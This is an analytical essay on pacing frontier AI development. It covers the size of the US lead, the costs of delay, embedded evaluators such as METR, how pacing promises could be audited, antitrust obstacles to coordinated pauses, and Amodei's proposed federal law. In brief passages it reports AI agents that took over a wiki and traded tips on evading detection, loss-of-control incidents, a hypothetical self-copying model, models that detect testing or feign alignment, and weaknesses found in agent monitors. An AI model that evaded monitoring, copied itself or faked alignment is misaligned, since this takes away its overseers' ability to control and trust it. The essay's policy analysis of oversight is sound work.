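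These figures measure different things. A model can nearly match the leader at one skill and lag far behind at others, and not every open-weight model is Chinese. Even so, a six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead or an eighth of a twelve-month one.

A permanent slowdown would reduce the leader's lead more than a one-time delay. Suppose the leader adds 60 days to each 180-day generation, which cuts its speed to 75% of what it was, while the follower moves at the leader's old speed. The follower gains a quarter of a month every month. It catches up after 16 months if it started four months behind, and after four years if it started twelve months behind.

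The calculation assumes that the follower doesn't depend on the leader. If the follower gets much of its progress from studying the leader's products and published research, it will slow down as it catches up, and may be unable to move ahead at the same speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, if the lead is judged by whether China would push the frontier forward itself. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chip exports. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so we don't know how much China would slow down as it caught up.

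A short lead also limits what a delay can achieve. If the leading developer is four months ahead and its followers don't slow down, it can postpone the arrival of a dangerous ability by at most about four months.

### Benefits that arrive later

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He asked the industry to slow down in the same essay in which he wrote that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

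If treatments discovered with AI saved a million lives a year, and a six-week delay in AI research postponed all of them by six weeks, the delay would lead to about 115,000 deaths. It would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by more than 0.115 percentage points.

Almost everything in this comparison is uncertain. Six weeks probably overestimates the medical delay, since clinical trials take years and researchers can keep using existing models. But no one can show that six more weeks of study would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. People who think the danger is negligible should object even to a short delay. Those who put the chance of catastrophe at several percent need only a small reduction in risk to justify waiting, but they should still ask whether the extra time would be used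 well.

Many businesses would lose little by waiting, according to an opinion piece in The National. It cites the Stanford 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of the organisations surveyed had used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, while agent use remained below 10% in almost every part. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Companies still have to connect AI to their own data, train staff and reorganise work, just as factories had to be redesigned before they could make full use of electric motors. They could spend years doing this with the models they already have.

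The figures are more than a year old in a fast-changing industry, and they are averages, which don't show the customers who would lose most. A six-week delay may go unnoticed by an insurer that hasn't yet trained its staff to use agents, but a mathematician who has reached the limit of the current models will notice it. Anthropic's revenue is also evidence that many paying customers move to new models quickly, whether or not they had reached the limits of the old ones. The argument is strongest for a short delay in new capabilities that leaves existing models on sale.

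### Chips that accumulate during a delay

Some critics fear that a delay will make the next jump in capability larger. A developer can keep buying chips during the delay and use them all when the delay ends, although it can't save unused computing time for later. If its computing power doubles every year, it will have about 8% more after six weeks, 19% more after 90 days and four times as much after two years. People would then have to adjust to one large jump without having seen the models in between.

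The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a six-week delay. Even after a long pause, more chips don't by themselves put the developer ahead of where it would have been without the pause. If the developer would have used the same chips in 2028 anyway, the pause gives the world more time before that point but fewer intermediate models to learn from.

During a delay, developers can use their chips to serve customers, run safety experiments or continue reinforcement learning on existing models. The first two reduce the waste of idle chips without adding much to the next jump in capability. But reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities during a delay that was meant to hold them back.

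Requiring a new study after each fixed gain in capability would reduce the jump that follows a pause. A regulator could also raise the limit on training gradually once the pause ends. Someone would have to enforce these limits after the pause, when every developer would have new chips and strongly want to use them.

### Influence from first place

If cautious developers slow down, less cautious ones may set the industry's standards. Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top". He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to make other companies copy them. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

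Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can still have some influence when it isn't in first place.

Thezvi gives that admission more weight, arguing that Anthropic's race for the lead encourages others to race too, and that a company doesn't have to be first if second place also gives it influence. He likes the recruiting method but suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

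Anthropic may have influenced other developers by holding back Mythos. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that within about a week of the model's announcement, OpenAI was also planning to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. OpenAI may have reached that decision by itself, since its own models were becoming dangerous in the same way. If it did follow Anthropic, then a developer can do as much for safety standards by giving up part of its lead as by keeping it.

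A company needs a strong model for its restraint to influence others. Nobody would have paid much attention if the tenth-best developer had withheld its latest release. A developer can probably give up a few weeks of its lead and keep its influence, but it would lose influence if it fell years behind. Consistent with this, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a condition that it would hold back only if it had a significant lead. In a close race, though, perhaps no developer will ever have one.

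### Who gains from a slowdown

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that favoured it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Anthropic's leaders believed what they said. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the concern was genuine but thought it hypocritical for a company with such fears to keep building AI.

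Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's latest proposals, Freedom Bunker reported. He expects that regulation designed for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a new company would avoid the expense at first but face it just as it became a serious competitor. It would then have much less money than Anthropic, which had raised $81 billion in its share offering.

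A common delay also appeals to the leading company because the companies stay in the same order if everyone slows down equally. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the race model, too, both companies prefer mutual delay, so a company can benefit from an agreement that also makes the public safer. But companies that agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which exists partly because agreements between competitors often benefit only the companies.

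Critics also suspect that Anthropic's warnings are publicity. Tech Trenches points out that each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic released a model about once a month that year. If launches are 30 days apart, a random day has a two-in-three chance of falling within ten days of one.

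Anthropic's private requests are better evidence. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. The bill would have let the government stop a model only by going to a judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of very large damage or many casualties. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a much stronger law. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or Anthropic may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass. Either way, a company's essays are an incomplete guide to the rules it wants.

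A company's motives are easier to judge when it accepts a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back for four months looks like such a case, but outsiders can't tell whether it was waiting for better safeguards or for more computing power. Big Technology asked at the time whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. Anthropic made a large computing agreement with Amazon in April and several with SpaceXAI from May onwards, so it was gaining access to more chips in the same months that it was improving the model's safeguards.

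## Outside evaluators who can check the pace

Anthropic's internal records would probably show whether it held Mythos back for lack of safeguards or for lack of chips. To check, an outside evaluator would have to read the tests behind the decision, the minutes of the meeting and the forecasts of computing power. Watching the data centres would not reveal the reason, because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, one training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

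### The records behind each promise

| Promise | Record that would confirm it | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | List of users with access, and the tests and minutes behind the decision | The company may be short of chips, and its staff may use the model throughout |
| 14-day wait before capability research | Date when training ended, and a log of every task given to the model | Staff may label capability work as safety work or use a late checkpoint |
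| Delayed training run | Schedule from before the decision, and logs of chip use | The original date may have been unrealistic, or a large run may appear as an experiment |
| Capability threshold | Every test run and its settings, including runs left out of the report | Poor tools or a small token budget can keep the score below the threshold |

A developer could hide a training run in a small category of its chip-use logs. Suppose it has 200,000 chips and postpones pretraining for six weeks. The chips supply about 200 million chip-hours in that time. If the developer logs 5% of them as miscellaneous experiments, those 10 million chip-hours could keep 20,000 chips training a new model for three weeks. An evaluator could still find the run by asking for the largest jobs, since pretraining uses thousands of linked chips for weeks.

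A schedule is convincing evidence of a delay only if the developer couldn't have written it afterwards. To show this, the developer could give evaluators a hash of the schedule file in advance. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. It doesn't reveal the schedule, but changing a single date would produce a different hash. When the developer later announced a delay, it would show evaluators the file, and they would recalculate the hash to check that it matched. Evaluators would have to accept only one schedule per model. Otherwise, the developer could register several and show whichever made the delay look longest.

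To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators need the test settings as well as the score. OpenAI notes that the software around a model can change how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. It also wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test examines. Evaluators also need the results from unreported runs, because a developer that tests a model under ten settings could publish only the lowest score.

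Incident reports help show whether safeguards work, but a short list may only mean that the company wasn't looking or didn't tell anyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers discovered OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to trade tips on evading detection. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator should therefore see the original alerts, including those that staff dismissed.

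### From informal tests to embedded evaluators

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal trials before release, with some non-public access and free computing credits but no formal commitment to access. By October 2025, Anthropic was showing METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR still had to assume that Anthropic had answered many questions in good faith, and it doubted that its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

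In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's published reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he admitted, in a passage that Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any pacing promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects evaluators to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

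Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan reported that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and publish without the company's editorial control. Altman agreed that employee-like access was a good idea and promised OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

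### What METR can see at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk-assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

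Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Most other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

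Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels, but theirs concern evaluators' access when testing a model for dangerous abilities. At AL1, which may be enough for a minor update, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At AL2, which suits a significant jump in capability, they receive substantial information and can see some of the model's internal values. At AL3, they receive comprehensive information, can examine all the model's internal calculations and can train it further. Charnock and colleagues think AL3 may suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

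An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every weight in a finished model without learning when the company began training its successor. METR's access at Anthropic is more useful for checking pace because it includes internal tools and colleagues who can explain what the evaluators see. But it excludes architecture. If Anthropic adopted a more efficient design, it could get a larger jump in capability from the same number of chips, and evaluators who counted chip-hours would miss it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

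METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which METR staff with close access looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR published the later one on 22 October, before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November, so neither exercise could have confirmed that the company keeps to it.

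### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro reported that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and checkpoints, depending on the evaluation. The terms differ widely, as thezvi shows in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limit |
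|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

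Thezvi thinks the four are good choices and welcomes the work, but he doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. The pilots are short, and the assessors can't read Slack, where staff discuss their daily work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's team can speak to.

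According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might learn when the RL run it examines started and stopped. But nobody has the job of confirming that OpenAI kept to a pause, or that a model passed its safety review before employees began to use it.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that colleagues used a new model for research before its review. If Apollo can't confirm this from the logs and OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

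OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans further embedded work. Transluce, for instance, intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. Some of the criticism may therefore be out of date within months. However, three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

### Why the companies hold back

Both companies worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This is reasonable because the same few organisations evaluate several developers. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Leaked details of how to get around a model's safeguards would also help criminals.

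Evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as restricting most logins to approved devices and letting researchers read only the transcripts they are authorised to see. METR's team embedded at Anthropic also keeps its work from colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

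Some protections would make the evaluation worse. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, but an engineer is less likely to admit in front of a company observer that a team broke a waiting period. METR has asked for private interviews. The companies have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but require more evaluators.

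Charnock and colleagues suggest less harmful measures, including temporary accounts, rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them, and records of every file they open. To check a 14-day wait, evaluators need the task log more than the most valuable secrets. They would sometimes have to read code to judge a task's purpose, but they could do that on the company's computers.

Evaluators also need to keep some information from the developers they evaluate. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the developer's information better than the evaluator's. If a company learns the test questions, it can train its model on them, and if it knows which week's logs the evaluators will read, it can be careful that week.

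### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside to notice dangerous bets before they harm the public. Clubic reported that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners have much more power than METR. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and keeps resident examiners at the largest. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners or put a subject off limits, and the regulator can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and its main power is to publish. It can publish more freely than bank examiners, whose findings on individual banks are mostly confidential.

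National banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, so an examiner's salary doesn't depend on pleasing one bank. But a bank can sometimes change its supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the Comptroller's office to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress voted to abolish the thrift office in 2010, after several of the largest firms it supervised had failed or needed rescue. AI companies have much more choice, because they decide who, if anyone, evaluates them.

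Examiners who spend years inside a bank may start to see its risks as the bank does. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. American law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised for a year after they leave their post. AI evaluators could accept the same rule, which would matter a good deal because the companies they inspect are also the field's richest employers.

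### Six people and too many records

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

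Six people could still check some promises fairly well by sampling. Suppose staff give a new model 50,000 tasks in its first 14 days, and 1% of them break the rule against capability research. If evaluators read 300 tasks chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.99^300). If only five tasks break the rule, the chance falls to about 3%, and one of those five might be work on a new training method for the successor. Evaluators can therefore use sampling to catch common breaches, but they will probably miss rare ones, however important, and they need a complete log of tasks to sample from.

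The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to get complete records. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt often found wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, Mother Jones reported. Better agents may ease the shortage of people, but evaluators would then need to check the agents, some of which the company under review might have made.

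Money may be less scarce than suitable people. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for about 140 researchers for a year. But an evaluator must be able to recognise when a model is only pretending to be aligned, and people with that skill can earn a great deal at the companies they would be evaluating.

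### Publishing without losing access

An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and wrote that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which shows how a company can influence a report without making threats.

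Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked closely on the same investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

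Sources told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had promised there would be none. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic became more open within days and gave METR the right to publish without a veto. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi noted that METR had questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Access has therefore not stopped METR from criticising the company.

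More than 200 researchers have asked in a letter that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Under Anthropic's own conditions, an evaluator must own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Neither the letter's proposals nor Anthropic's conditions would prevent a company from choosing a milder evaluator the next year. A fund paid for by all frontier developers could appoint evaluators for fixed terms of several years, so that no company could end a contract because of an unwelcome report.

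### Annual audits and a register of auditors

Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a federal law, which would require AI companies to give these evaluators access rather than leaving it voluntary. Two state measures would add other parts of a supervisory system.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. These audits don't depend on a company's goodwill, and expecting one gives staff a reason to keep honest records. But annual audits come too late to enforce most pacing promises. If Anthropic kept releasing an Opus model about every 60 days, an auditor would review six of them at once. If a company broke a 14-day wait on a random day of the year, the next audit would come six months later on average, when the model's successor might already be on sale. Embedded evaluators could notice the breach in the same week.

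California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry would help the public and smaller developers find out who audits AI, and if entries had to list clients, it could show when an auditor works almost entirely for one company. It wouldn't by itself increase the number of auditors or give them access to developers' records.

The result of an audit also depends on which document the auditor checks the company against. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complains that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. An auditor who used only such a document could approve a company that had ignored its own 14-day wait.

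## Coordination between companies, law and treaties

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, none of its rivals had to wait, and Google released four new models within two months. A promise binds only the company that makes it, and even if every company made one, the promises might not produce a common pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits how its researchers use a finished model, while OpenAI's proposed thresholds limit how capable a model may become, so a company could follow either policy without following the other.

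Some promises also depend on what rivals do. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company says this and none goes first, they can all keep their word without slowing down. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end condition and an adjudicator. Companies can settle these points among themselves, a government can impose them, or several governments can agree on them.

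### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such an arrangement in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
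3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that a new Anthropic model can copy itself to outside computers. Today Anthropic would fall behind its competitors if it stopped work on the model, which gives it a reason to doubt the test. Under the scheme, OpenAI, Google and Meta would stop work on comparable models too, so Anthropic would lose much less by admitting the failure.

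Under this scheme, a single false alarm would also stop several companies. If five developers each test six generations a year, and each test has a 2% chance of failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Developers might then press for easier tests. If a second, independent test with the same error rate had to confirm each failure, the chance would fall to about 1%. The scheme would also need to define a "similar" model, since a developer told to stop will want to show that its own is different.

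Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

| Version | Why other developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still real |
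| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few types outright, without considering the companies' reasons, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A court could well treat a pausing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell certain products for a time.

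Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding among its members because low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

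Developers can't easily avoid the problem by designing the agreement better. Felstead points out that a pause would need commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, and that these would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight advises in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court would see a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a joint investment in safety research that left each company to set its own timetable. The joint investment is safer for the companies, but it doesn't slow their releases.

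Antitrust officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety in general. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He may be right about talking, but joint limits on progress may still need the government's help, as Amodei argues.

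### Ways to make an agreement lawful

Amodei asked in September for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

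Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He suspected them of wanting to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Hardly any of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though many thought official guidance would be useful.

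The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The process could be fairly quick, but the letter doesn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. The department and the FTC have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work.

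A government request wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust claims either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their joint buying programme. The Supreme Court ruled that only a procedure laid down by Congress could give them immunity. The Defense Production Act contains such a procedure, which allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants an antitrust defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But the procedure exists mainly to get more goods to where they are needed, so an agreement to supply less would be an unusual use of it.

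Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026. Companies and outside experts would write common tests that a model would have to pass to meet the standard. One of the Chamber's experts thought that such a body could work within existing law. American courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, but the statute that guarantees this does not protect the companies that take part. Companies have abused such bodies before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers. A standards body for AI would therefore need many members who don't work for developers, and its tests would have to leave each company free to decide how to pass them.

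An American exemption would also leave the companies exposed to EU law, which prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. A legal duty to pause avoids most of these difficulties, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei outlined a federal law on 30 November. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five elements in detail:

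1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
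3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values.

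The plan goes well beyond the one Amodei published in June because it also covers training and internal use. Amodei had asked for a power to block or deter deployment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's power over aircraft. The wider coverage is important because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts anyone can specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they chose to. The second principle partly addresses this, since a regulator with its own test results wouldn't have to rely on the company's report. But the regulator would face the same difficulties as today's evaluators, including models that recognise when they are being tested.

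Other critics think the plan permits too much. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His objection holds for the waiting period by itself, because a company could make a larger jump after each wait. It is weaker against the fifth principle, which would allow an agency to stop such a jump, though whether the agency would do so depends on thresholds that nobody has set.

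Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail, because scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Their argument supports a simpler rule, such as the one in the bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. But officials enforcing a permanent ban would still need some measure of capability to decide which systems counted as superintelligent.

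Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what it proposes. He points out that the draft bill Anthropic promoted in October would have overridden some state AI laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than Congress. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public, which would show more clearly than another essay whether the company will back such a law.

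### What existing rules can delay

| Measure | Release | Training run | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Regulators could block it | Regulators could block it | Regulators could block it |
| White House accord | No legal force | No legal force | No legal force |
| Trump's executive order on AI | No compulsory tests | No compulsory tests | No compulsory tests |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Disclosure of general policy | Disclosure of risk assessments |
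| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Disclosure of general policy | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Notification | Little direct power |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Ignoring the accord would not break any law, though it may embarrass the company.

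The United States does not require developers to submit AI models for government vetting before release. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, he was still asking Congress for mandatory tests. Government testers see some models before release, but only when the developer allows it.

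The government can restrict a model with an export control directive, as it did in 2026 when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law lets officials act quickly, but it doesn't require them to apply a published safety test or say what a developer must do to get a model approved. Amodei's June plan would have let the government block models only for four named risks and added protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

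California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. The law gives no official the power to stop a model, but it does require companies to follow their own frameworks. California could therefore fine a company that promised a 14-day wait in its framework and then broke that promise, though a company can avoid this risk by not making the promise.

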